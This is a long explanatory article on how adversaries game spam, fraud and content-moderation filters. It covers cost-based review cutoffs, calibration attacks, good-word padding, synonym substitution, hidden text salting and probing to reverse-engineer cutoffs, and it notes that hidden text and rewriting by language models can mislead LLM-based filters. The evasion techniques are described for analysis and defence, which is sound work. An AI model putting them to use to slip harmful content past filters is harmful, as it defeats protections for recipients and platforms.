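# How adversaries game the score cutoffs of spam, fraud and content-moderation filters, and what this teaches about language model pipelines

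## How score-based filters decide, and what it means to game them

A score-based filter is a program that scores each incoming item by how likely it is to be harmful, then treats the item according to its score. Mail servers use such filters against spam, payment companies against stolen cards, and social networks against posts that break their rules. The score at which the filter's action changes is called a cutoff, or threshold. Many filters have two cutoffs. The filter allows items below the lower cutoff and blocks items above the upper one. The uncertain items in between form the review band, and the filter passes them to a person or a stronger model, which is called escalation. The score, its cutoffs and the action attached to each range together make up a gate.

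To get past a filter, a spammer only needs a message that scores on the passing side of the cutoff, even if the message is harmful.

### One email, one payment, one post

Rspamd, a program that mail servers use to check incoming messages, scores each message by adding up points. In an example from its documentation, a message fails the checks on who sent it, has a subject line in capitals, comes from an address on a blocklist, links to a domain with a record of abuse, and resembles earlier spam in its wording. Its points total 14.88. Rspamd rejects messages at 15, so it lets this one through with a spam label in the header, as it does with any message scoring from 6 up to 15. The recipient's mail program can use the label to file the message in a spam folder. If an administrator lowered the upper cutoff to 12, Rspamd would reject the same message with the same score.

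Card payments work on a different scale. The payment company Stripe scores them from 0 to 99, and by default counts 65 and above as elevated risk and 75 and above as high risk. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows three sample payments: Stripe authorised the one that scored 23, put the one that scored 68 in the merchant's manual review queue, and blocked the one that scored 92. (The queue is an option on some plans; without it, elevated payments go through.)

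Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses separate systems to score posts and to act on them. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a second system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the score ranges in words: the system may remove a post when it is "near-certain" of a violation, and it queues less certain cases for review teams.

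Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it treats as legitimate. With the scores held fixed, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Meta's recent changes give a rough idea of the size of this tradeoff. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. It then raised its cutoffs, added layers of review in some cases and switched off some of its worst systems. By the end of March 2025 mistakes in the United States had halved, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Over the same months the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.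 Meta attributes the first rise to a spike in March and the second partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. The rise in harmful content looks small compared with the drop in mistakes, but Meta changed several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the cutoffs.

An error rate also depends heavily on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of everything people posted, while the earlier figure of one in ten was a share of removals, so the two figures don't show a hundredfold improvement. For example, a platform that removes 0.5% of all posts and gets a tenth of those removals wrong has wrongly removed 0.05% of all posts.

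### Where two cutoffs come from

Suppose the filter knows the probability *p* that an item is harmful. Letting the item through costs something only if it is harmful, so on average it costs *p* times the cost of a miss. Blocking costs something only if the item is legitimate: (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful block. A review costs the same either way, provided the reviewer always gets it right. Choosing the cheapest action each time gives a rule:

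- pass the item if *p* × cost of a miss is below the cost of a review;
- block it if (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrongful block is below the cost of a review;
- otherwise, review it.

Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100, a wrongful block 20 and a review 5, and let *p* be the probability that an item is bad. The filter should pass the item when 100*p* < 5, which means *p* is below 0.05, and block it when 20(1 − *p*) < 5, which means *p* is above 0.75. It should send everything in between to a person for review.

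| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 19.6 | 5 | pass |
| 0.30 | 30 | 14 | 5 | review |
| 0.60 | 60 | 8 | 5 | review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 5 | block |

The simplest version of this idea is Chow's rule, from 1970, which assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of *c* to a review, so that the cutoffs fall at *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. This is convenient for an honest engineer, because the filter's probabilities can be imprecise far from a cutoff. It also means that a sender gains only by moving a message's score across a cutoff. Lowering the Rspamd message's score from 14.88 to 7 would achieve nothing, while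 a message at 6.1 would lose its spam label if its score fell by slightly more than 0.1.

The review band exists only if the cost of a review is low enough. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general condition that a review must cost more than a correct decision and less than an error. With the numbers above, the band shrinks as the cost of a review rises, and it disappears when that cost reaches about 16.7. The filter then has a single cutoff at one sixth, where passing and blocking have the same expected cost.

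Costs of 100 and 20 might suit a shop that ships expensive goods to whoever holds the card. In email, a wrongful block is usually worse than a miss. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argues that a missed spam is a slight irritation, while a legitimate message that the server deletes without trace can do serious harm, and he uses a ratio of one to ten for illustration. If a miss costs 10, a wrongful block 100 and a review 5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.95. But designers seldom know the ratio. Fawcett describes an early filter that called a message spam only above a probability of 0.999. Without a review option, that cutoff is right only if losing a good message is 999 times as bad as seeing a spam message. Fawcett calls the methods of the time ad hoc, and thinks only the end user can estimate the trade-off. Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014), in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, calculated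 the cutoffs of a three-folder system from stated costs, and report that fewer legitimate messages were classified as spam.

The rule changes again when reviewers are limited. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) fix the number of reviews and look for the pair of cutoffs that uses them best. If the aim is accuracy alone, reviewers should take the items scored closest to 0.5, where a person's answer adds most. If the two kinds of error instead have costs of 100 and 20, a review saves most at a score of one sixth, or about 0.17, so a short-staffed team should keep reviewing items near that score and drop those around 0.7 first.

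### What the rule takes for granted

All of this rests on three assumptions. The first is calibration, which means that scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow derived his results for a designer with complete knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that later researchers found the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Rspamd's points are not probabilities, so the rule can't be applied to them until someone has counted how many messages at each score are spam. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* does present the company's classic risk score as the probability of a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. Even then, fraud is hard to count, because a merchant who blocks a payment never finds out whether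 it was fraudulent. This is presumably one reason Stripe alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

A middling score also reflects only one kind of doubt. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where an item resembles both classes, from novelty, where the training data held little or nothing like it. A filter can give a novel item a confidently low score, which keeps it out of the review band.

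The second assumption, which Muric and Minton openly make for simplicity, is that reviewers are correct. If reviewers instead overlook one harmful item in ten, a review costs 5 plus a tenth of the expected cost of a miss, or 5 + 10*p*. The lower cutoff barely moves, from 0.05 to about 0.056, but the upper one drops from 0.75 to 0.5, because it no longer makes sense to send probable fraud to reviewers who will miss some of it.

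The third assumption is that senders do not respond to the rule. This is reasonable when classifying tumours or handwritten digits, but spammers read about filters and can adapt to them.

### Breaking calibration without touching the filter

If 1,000 messages all score 0.02 and 20 of them are spam, the filter is perfectly calibrated at this score. At the costs above, letting them all through costs 2,000 and reviewing them would cost 5,000, so the filter should let them through.

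Now a spammer works out how to write spam that scores 0.02 and sends 500 copies. The group grows to 1,500 messages, 520 of them spam, which raises the spam share from 2% to about 35%. Passing the group costs 52,000, while reviewing it would cost 7,500. Under the cost rule, all 1,500 messages belong in the review band, but the filter passes them because they still score 0.02. Nobody has changed the filter's weights, cutoffs or training data. Just 32 of the new messages would have been enough to make passing the group the wrong decision, by pushing the spam share past 5%.

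The filter was calibrated for the mail it used to receive, and the spammer changed that mail. Calibration depends on both the filter and the mail that reaches it. The change broke what Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption. Many learning methods rely on this assumption, which is that the items a filter receives in use come from the same distribution as the items it was trained on. Attackers who control some of the training items or some of the items in use can easily break it.

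The defender can count again, find that 35% of messages at this score are spam, and escalate every message with that score. But the defender would then be paying people to read 980 legitimate messages in order to catch 520 spam ones, and the spammer could still aim for another score.

### What counts as threshold gaming

Threshold gaming means shaping an item, or a series of items, so that its score falls on the side of the cutoff the sender wants. Three related things look similar to whoever runs the filter.

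Poisoning changes a filter by corrupting its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues controlled 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, a filter that labels mid-range scores "unsure", and made it useless. Threshold gaming leaves the filter unchanged and alters the item to move its score across the cutoff.

Ordinary drift is change that would have happened even if no filter existed. Fawcett's examples include a short-lived craze in April 2003 for playing cards of Iraq's most wanted, which spammers advertised heavily, and the word "christmas", which surges in spam late in the year. Drift can ruin calibration as thoroughly as an attacker can. In one mailbox that Fawcett cites, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. If a score of 0.02 accurately gave the probability of spam on the 32% day, and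 only the proportion of spam changed, a message with that score would have about a 28% chance of being spam on the 90% day. So a bad calibration figure does not prove that anyone is gaming the filter. The distribution of errors across score ranges is a better clue, since a change in the overall share of spam shifts every range, while crafted items collect in the ranges their senders were aiming for. Ordinary drift also does not react to the defender's corrections, whereas an adversary can.

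Honest compliance is harder to separate from gaming, because rules exist to make people change what they send. A seller who rewrites a refused advert until the filter accepts it has shaped an item to get a score. Whether this is gaming depends on what the rewriting did. If the advert made a false medical claim and the seller removed it, the score fell because the harm was gone, and the filter worked as intended. If the product itself is illegal and the seller only found new words for it, this is evasion, which means changing a harmful item so that an unchanged filter lets it through. A third seller might have a lawful product whose refusal was a false positive, and drop a phrase that happened to resemble a scam. By the letter of the definition, this seller is gaming the cutoff too, even though the filter makes one fewer mistake as a result.

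The definition of gaming should therefore require that the score changes while the harm behind it does not. This excludes the first seller and includes the other two, and it makes evasion the harmful part of gaming. It seems right to include the third seller, because the method is the same and it teaches sellers in general which phrases to avoid, including those with something to hide. The gate's record is the same in all three cases, with a refusal, some edits and then an acceptance.

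The size of an edit doesn't show whether the content is still harmful either. Meta describes a misleading image about public health and two altered versions of it. One is a screenshot with a computer's menu bar along the top, which changes many pixels but leaves the image just as harmful. The other looks almost identical to the original, but two changed words make the headline true and remove the harm. Meta says this is fairly easy for people to judge but hard for its technology. The screenshot also shows why the definition should include the sender's aim, since many people take screenshots without trying to evade a filter.

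### The Berkeley taxonomy

The standard map of attacks on learned filters comes from the group at the University of California, Berkeley, that carried out the SpamBayes work. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes. On the first, an attack either influences the training data ("causative") or leaves training alone and exploits the filter as it stands ("exploratory"). On the second, it either lets harm in, through false negatives ("integrity"), or shuts legitimate items out, usually through false positives ("availability"). Their spam examples for the first two axes are these:

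| | Lets harm in | Shuts legitimate items out |
|---|---|---|
| **Influences training** | Harmless messages reuse the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter accepts the campaign | Spam full of ordinary words gets into the training data, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Leaves training alone** | A spammer disguises or rewords spam until it passes | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam run, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

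The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular item, such as a rival's bid for a contract, while in an indiscriminate attack any item in a broad class will do. The three axes together give eight classes of attack, though each axis in the taxonomy is a spectrum.

Threshold gaming belongs in the bottom row, mostly in the bottom left cell. Barreno and colleagues found few bottom-right attacks on the learning part of a filter. They suspect that an attacker who wants to cut off a victim's service but can't influence the training has easier ways to do it.

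Two features of real filters, retraining and the review band, fit the map badly. Rspamd can train its word statistics on mail it has just scored, and in a sample configuration it learns as legitimate any message that it delivers normally with a score of −0.5 or less. A spam message that scores that low gets delivered and also trains the filter to treat similar mail as legitimate, so an exploratory attack becomes a causative one with no extra effort from the spammer. The review band fits badly because Barreno and colleagues limit their analysis to two classes, on the ground that most systems in practice make a single fundamental distinction, and leave filters with a third label to future work. An attack that only sends more items to reviewers produces neither a false positive nor a false negative in their sense. This middle range matters more now that moderation systems use language models.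 Meta said in 2025 that it uses them to take posts out of the review queue when they are highly confident that a post breaks no rule, which adds another cutoff inside the band.

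## Adding innocent words to lower a spam score

The spammer who sent 500 messages scoring 0.02 needed a way to lower the score. One of the oldest is the good-word attack, which leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words that usually appear in legitimate mail. It suits the naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, because that filter adds up a score for each word in the message.

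### How the words add up

A naive Bayes filter learns from mail that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word, it compares how often the word occurs in the two kinds of mail. Its score for a new message is a sum of logarithms:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term in the spam score reflects the share of all mail that is spam. Each word then adds a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds the cutoff.

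For example, with logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 means that a word is twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and that the filter blocks any message scoring above 3, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 that it is spam.

| Word | How common it is | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 16 times as common in spam | +4 | 4 |
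| free | 4 times as common in spam | +2 | 6 |
| click | twice as common in spam | +1 | 7 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 | 5 |
| attached | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 | 3 |
| Thursday | twice as common in legitimate mail | −1 | 2 |

The first three words alone give the message a score of 7, or odds of 128 to 1 that it is spam, so the filter blocks it. Adding the other three words lowers the score to 2, and the message passes with its mortgage offer unchanged. A spammer can cancel any positive total by adding enough words with negative weights.

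The filter's "naive" assumption, that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail, makes this even easier. In real mail, "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" often appear together, so the second and third add little evidence once the first is present, but the filter counts each of them in full.

### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They tested both filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Both filters add up weights and compare the sum with a cutoff, but naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own frequencies, while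 maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set each filter's cutoff so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. At that rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Blocking 10% would be terrible for a real mail service, but they attributed some of it to users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. They also briefly tried 5%, and the filters were easier to beat.

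They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the cutoff. On this scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of all blocked spam through, and adding a single word with a weight of −0.01 moves the median message 1% of the way to the cutoff.

The first simulated spammers had no access to the filter and had to guess which innocent words to add. The table shows how many words they would have to add, with each kind of guess, to get the median blocked spam through.

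| How the spammer picks words | Text the words come from | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Dictionary | score rises | score rises |
| Most frequent words | Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| | Usenet posts | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in the text, rare in spam | Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
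| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| | Usenet posts | 257 | 149 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam raises its score. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of that spam already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. Adding 132 random words to the median blocked message would double its distance above a naive Bayes filter's cutoff.

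Adding the most common English words lowers a message's spam score, but they are also common in spam, so their weights are close to zero and it takes about a thousand of them to get under the cutoff. Spammers need words that are common in ordinary text and rare in spam. Spam is easy to collect, so anyone can use public sources to calculate the ratio of a word's frequency in ordinary text to its frequency in spam, which is close to the calculation that naive Bayes performs.

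The best results, 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy, depend on choosing the right source text for the filter. News articles are the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and the reverse is true of Usenet. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would need about 256 words from spoken English to be safe against both. The figures are also extrapolations from typical weights. One of them, 898 frequent Usenet words, exceeds the 865 words on the list.

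### What test messages add

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better, by sending test messages and looking at which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's search starts by finding a message that scores just above the cutoff, where one good word is enough to tip it over. It then tries dictionary words one at a time, and any word that gets the message through must have a negative weight. A longer version of the search also works out which of these words have the largest weights. (How few queries such a search can manage in theory is a separate problem, which the same two researchers took up in a companion paper.)

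| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no access | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Shortening a list from 59 words to 29 took over 60,000 test messages, and whether that is worth the effort depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages are reasonable for someone who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

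### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Nine added words were enough to get spam past the maximum entropy filter, while the less accurate naive Bayes filter took 29. The average negative weight was nearly the same in both filters, at −0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes, but the most negative weight was −0.63 for maximum entropy and only −0.13 for naive Bayes. A single feature in the maximum entropy filter could therefore cover almost two thirds of the distance to the cutoff.

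The maximum entropy filter's accuracy and its weakness both seem to come from its training, which can put a lot of weight on the few features that best separate spam from legitimate mail. This works well as long as spammers don't know which features those are, but they can find them by sending test messages. Spammers who have to guess will mostly pick words with ordinary weights, and in the guessing attacks naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat.

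Lowd and Meek tried to make a maximum entropy filter harder to beat by training it with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and an even stronger penalty would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail. So a filter's error rate on past mail is a poor predictor of how well it will work against someone who can test it.

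### Retraining, and how far it helps

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter often, so that words which spammers overuse stop counting as good. (They doubted that giving inconsistent answers would help, since the spammer could just send more test messages.)

To test retraining, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they added good words to each spam message, one at a time, until it passed the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message unchanged. They then added this half to the training data, duplicating it so that the 5,000 new messages would influence the filters despite the 500,000 old ones, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

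Before retraining, padding spam with the most effective innocent words cut the amount blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, the amount of padded spam each filter blocked was within 1.4% of the amount of unpadded spam it had originally blocked.

That is a striking recovery, but the experiment didn't test whether spammers could find new good words to get past the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates using results on test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They call the study preliminary and say that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that retraining helps, but point out that it works only when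 the new spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

### Did padding work on real mail?

People who built spam filters disagreed for years about whether adding innocent words would work. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that it would mostly fail because spammers couldn't know which words to add. The most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of their friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ from person to person.

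Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, an article for the security magazine Virus Bulletin, collected the claims on each side. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold filters of other kinds, said that padding fooled Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, noted that the opinions seemed to depend on the product. (In that debate "poisoning" covered any added words, including words that only help one message through and leave the training data alone.)

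The experiments disagreed too. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message in 2004, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. In the same year Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took one short advert for a spyware remover, made 1,000 padded copies at each length, and ran them through two filters. The first, CRM114, caught every copy. The second was SpamBayes, the filter with the "unsure" label:

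| Words added | Random: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common English: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding 50 common words moved nearly every copy of the message into SpamBayes's review band for unsure messages, but none passed as legitimate. Crossing that second cutoff took about 100 words. Graham-Cumming's article slightly overstates the result when it says 50 words were enough to get a message past the filter, since someone may still look at an unsure message and delete it.

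Critics of this test said that the messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. The test also used a single advert, and Wittel and Wu themselves asked for a larger trial. But the header objection doesn't apply to the results of Lowd and Meek, whose filters used many header features and still let padded spam through. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Webb and others that used about a million messages and four filters. Accuracy was as high as 98% on normal mail, but fell to between 50% and 75% on spam that the researchers had mixed with pieces of legitimate messages.

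I think Graham's argument survives all this, but for a narrower case.

When a filter learns from one person's mail, the good words, which lower a message's spam score, are private. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all their Hotmail users because each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one. A spammer who finds the good words for a shared filter can add them to spam sent to anyone who uses it.

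Graham-Cumming concluded that the problem is "real, but either impractical or defeatable". "Impractical" fits one attack in the article, which took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. To defeat such attacks, he advised retraining regularly and giving spammers no feedback. Blocking remote images stops a spammer from learning whether a stranger opened a message, but the spammer can still open an account with the same mail provider and check the inbox, so "defeatable" looks optimistic for free webmail.

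Retraining can also make a filter worse, because padded spam can poison the training data. Graham-Cumming cites a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who put common English words into the spam used for training and testing. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

### Replacing words instead of adding them

A block of unrelated words is itself a sign of spam, and some filters looked for it. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, tried replacing suspicious words with synonyms that had lower spam probabilities. This partly gets around Graham's objection, because although the good words may differ for every recipient, everyone gets much the same spam, so the bad words are widely known. The bad words also change slowly. In three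 spam archives from 2006, about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month were also in the top 100 of another month.

They ran 100 spam messages through three filters before and after the replacement. The number that got through rose from 25 to 56 with DSPAM, which relies mostly on Bayesian scoring, but only from 25 to 32 with SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 with Gmail.

SpamAssassin held up better because it caps how many points a message's words can add or subtract, which limits what a spammer can gain by changing them. Its Bayesian part, which scores the words, can contribute between −2.6 and +3.5 points, and the cutoff is 5. Some messages in the test got more than 10 points for a single link on a blocklist, so even the most innocent wording would leave them above 7 unless something else lowered the score. However, a spammer can also change the link.

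The method also had trouble finding suitable synonyms. "Viagra" has none, and even with the more aggressive setting, the program found no replacement for 23% of the words it tried to change. It also turned "weight loss results" into "weight passing results".

### Scoring the parts separately

Jorgensen and colleagues countered this attack with multiple-instance learning. Their filter splits a message into parts and treats the whole message as spam if any part looks like spam, so innocent words in one part can't offset spam-like words in another.

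Splitting the words by their own weights worked best, with spammy words in one part, neutral words in a second and innocent words in a third. The researchers tested this on 36,674 messages in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added as many as 500 innocent words to half of the spam, and adjusted the cutoffs so that 90% of the flagged messages were spam.

| Filter | Share of spam caught, no padding | With 500 good words in half the spam |
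|---|---|---|
| Split by word weight | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam was padded, so naive Bayes's score of 0.500 suggests that it caught the unpadded half and almost none of the padded half. By the same reasoning, the filter that split by weight caught roughly 89% of the padded messages, even though its training data contained no padded spam.

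The protection makes the filter slightly less accurate than logistic regression on ordinary mail. Ignoring innocent words altogether made the filter immune to padding, but it then caught at most 76% of spam. Filters count innocent words because they are evidence that a message is legitimate.

Splitting a message by position is much weaker. When the researchers scattered the good words through the text instead of putting them at the end, the top-and-bottom filter caught only 51% of spam. When the spammer knew exactly which training data and words the filter used, and padded every spam message with good words, even the best version caught only 74%, though ordinary filters caught less than 6%. Splitting by weight should also do little against synonyms, because they replace the words that mark a message as spam.

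### Hidden padding in current email

The drawback of the old padding was that recipients could see it. Modern emails are built like web pages, so a spammer can include text that the mail program never displays, for instance by setting its font size to zero. Security companies call this hidden text salting.

Adding innocent words is common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes a phishing campaign, running since April 2026, whose emails promise expiring rewards and gift cards but also contain hidden stories or project notes. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found meaningful invisible text in 59 phishing emails, or 15% of its sample. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* (2025), based on more than a year of monitoring, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, although its count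 also includes hidden tracking images and layouts for different screen sizes.

The padding has improved since spammers used random words. Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a spammer could disguise a word list as plausible text by copying paragraphs from the internet or generating sentences with a language model. Spammers now do both. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (Bertiger and Wescott, 2026) shows a fake cloud storage notice containing the text of a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message containing a passage from a romance novel. According to Barracuda, generative AI lets attackers give every email its own harmless story at almost no cost.

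There is much less evidence that this technique works. Bertiger and Wescott's employer, Sublime Security, caught both of their examples, using signs such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine cases where it would (*Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, 2026). In an example that Cisco Talos published in January 2025, hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to record an English phishing email as French, but the example doesn't show that the email got through because of this. In a demonstration on a single phishing email, Talos also found that hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, read the email's purpose, from requesting action to scheduling a meeting.

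Nearly all of these sources sell email filters, so they have the same problem as the vendors' claims of 2006. They also mostly count messages they detected, so their counts would miss any message whose padding worked perfectly.

The most direct defence is to remove hidden text before scoring, so that the filter scores what the recipient will see. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) does this before analysing any message. A filter can also take a picture of the displayed email and read the text from that, as Microsoft's can.

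Hiding text from a filter can also make spam easier to detect. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a campaign that put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter might no longer recognise them. This hides words that raise the spam score instead of adding words that lower it. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages a day in February 2026. Microsoft says that other layers, such as sender reputation and link checks, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Those characters almost never occur in ordinary mail, apart from the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, so they became a good way to spot the campaign. In May the senders largely stopped using them but continued the campaign.

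If the filter strips out hidden text, the spammer has to put the padding where people can read it, and its position affects whether the filter catches the spam. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two small, older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters and tested them on spam padded with good words chosen to fool a different kind of filter. When the words came at the start, both models missed all the spam. When the words came at the end of messages from the Enron email collection, the models missed between 1% and 6%, compared with 1% to 4% without padding.

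Tang and Li think the opening words shape how the models read the rest. A simpler explanation is that the models read only the first 32 tokens, or word pieces, of each message, so padding at the start could push most of the spam past that limit. Jorgensen and colleagues saw the reverse in a filter that read only the first 2,500 bytes. It seemed fairly resistant to padding at the end of a message until they let it read further. A result like Tang and Li's 100% is therefore weak evidence about a current model that reads the whole email.

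Rewriting a message may be a bigger problem for filters than adding innocent words to it. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster from Washington State University, reports on a detector that caught 99.7% of phishing emails. The detector still caught 95.9% with harmless words added at the start and 99.0% with them added at the end, but it caught 88.0% when a language model rewrote the emails as polished business messages.

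## Finding the cutoff by sending test cases

Sending test messages to shorten the lists of good words is an example of probing, which means sending test items to a filter and using its responses to find the cutoff. Probing works on payment filters as well as mail filters, and it is faster when each response reveals more information.

### Answers, scores and silence

A shop might hold every order above a fixed amount for review. A fraudster who knows that this limit is between £0 and £1,000 can find it by placing orders that differ only in their amount. The first order is for £500. If the shop holds it, the limit is below £500; otherwise, it is at least £500. Each later order tests the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten orders narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to less than £1.

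In general, finding a cutoff to within *d* in a range of width *R* takes log₂(*R*/*d*) answers, rounded up, so extra precision takes few extra answers. Finding the shop's limit to within a penny would take 17 orders, only seven more.

A numeric score reveals much more than a yes or no. In the earlier naive Bayes example, a message scored 7 against a cutoff of 3, and adding "meeting" brought it down to 5. A spammer who can see scores learns from that one test that the word lowers the score by 2, but one who sees only whether the message arrives can't tell that the word helped, because the filter blocks the message at both scores. This is why Lowd and Meek's search for good words had to start from a message close to the cutoff.

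Some filters silently drop the messages they block. A spammer with an account behind the filter can still tell when a test message is blocked, because it never arrives. Without an account, the spammer can only compare totals, such as how many replies two versions of an advert get, which is slow and noisy.

### Reverse engineering a filter

A real mail filter weighs hundreds of thousands of features, so searching along one line is not enough. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their study of good words, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many tests an adversary needs in general, a problem they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

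Their adversary knows which features the filter uses and starts with one item that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The adversary can submit any other item and see whether it passes. There is also an ideal item, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and every change to it has a cost:

cost(*x*) = the sum, over all features *i*, of *aᵢ* × |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*\*|

Here *x*\* is the ideal item and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advert would have a higher cost than removing most other words. In the simplest version every *aᵢ* is 1, so the total cost is the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

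The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any item that passes. Finding that exact item may take too many tests, so Lowd and Meek also accept one whose cost is at most *k* times the minimum. They call a type of filter *k*-learnable if some method always finds such an item with a polynomial number of tests. That is, the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting items. If it grew exponentially, each added feature could double the number of tests.

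For a linear filter, which adds up weighted features, the answer depends on whether the features are continuous (amounts that can take any value) or Boolean (a word is either present or absent). With continuous features, the method goes like this:

1. Start from the blocked item and change its features one at a time to match the passing item. At some point the verdict flips, so the last feature changed must carry weight.
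2. Adjust that feature by halving until the item sits almost exactly on the cutoff, then move it a known distance away.
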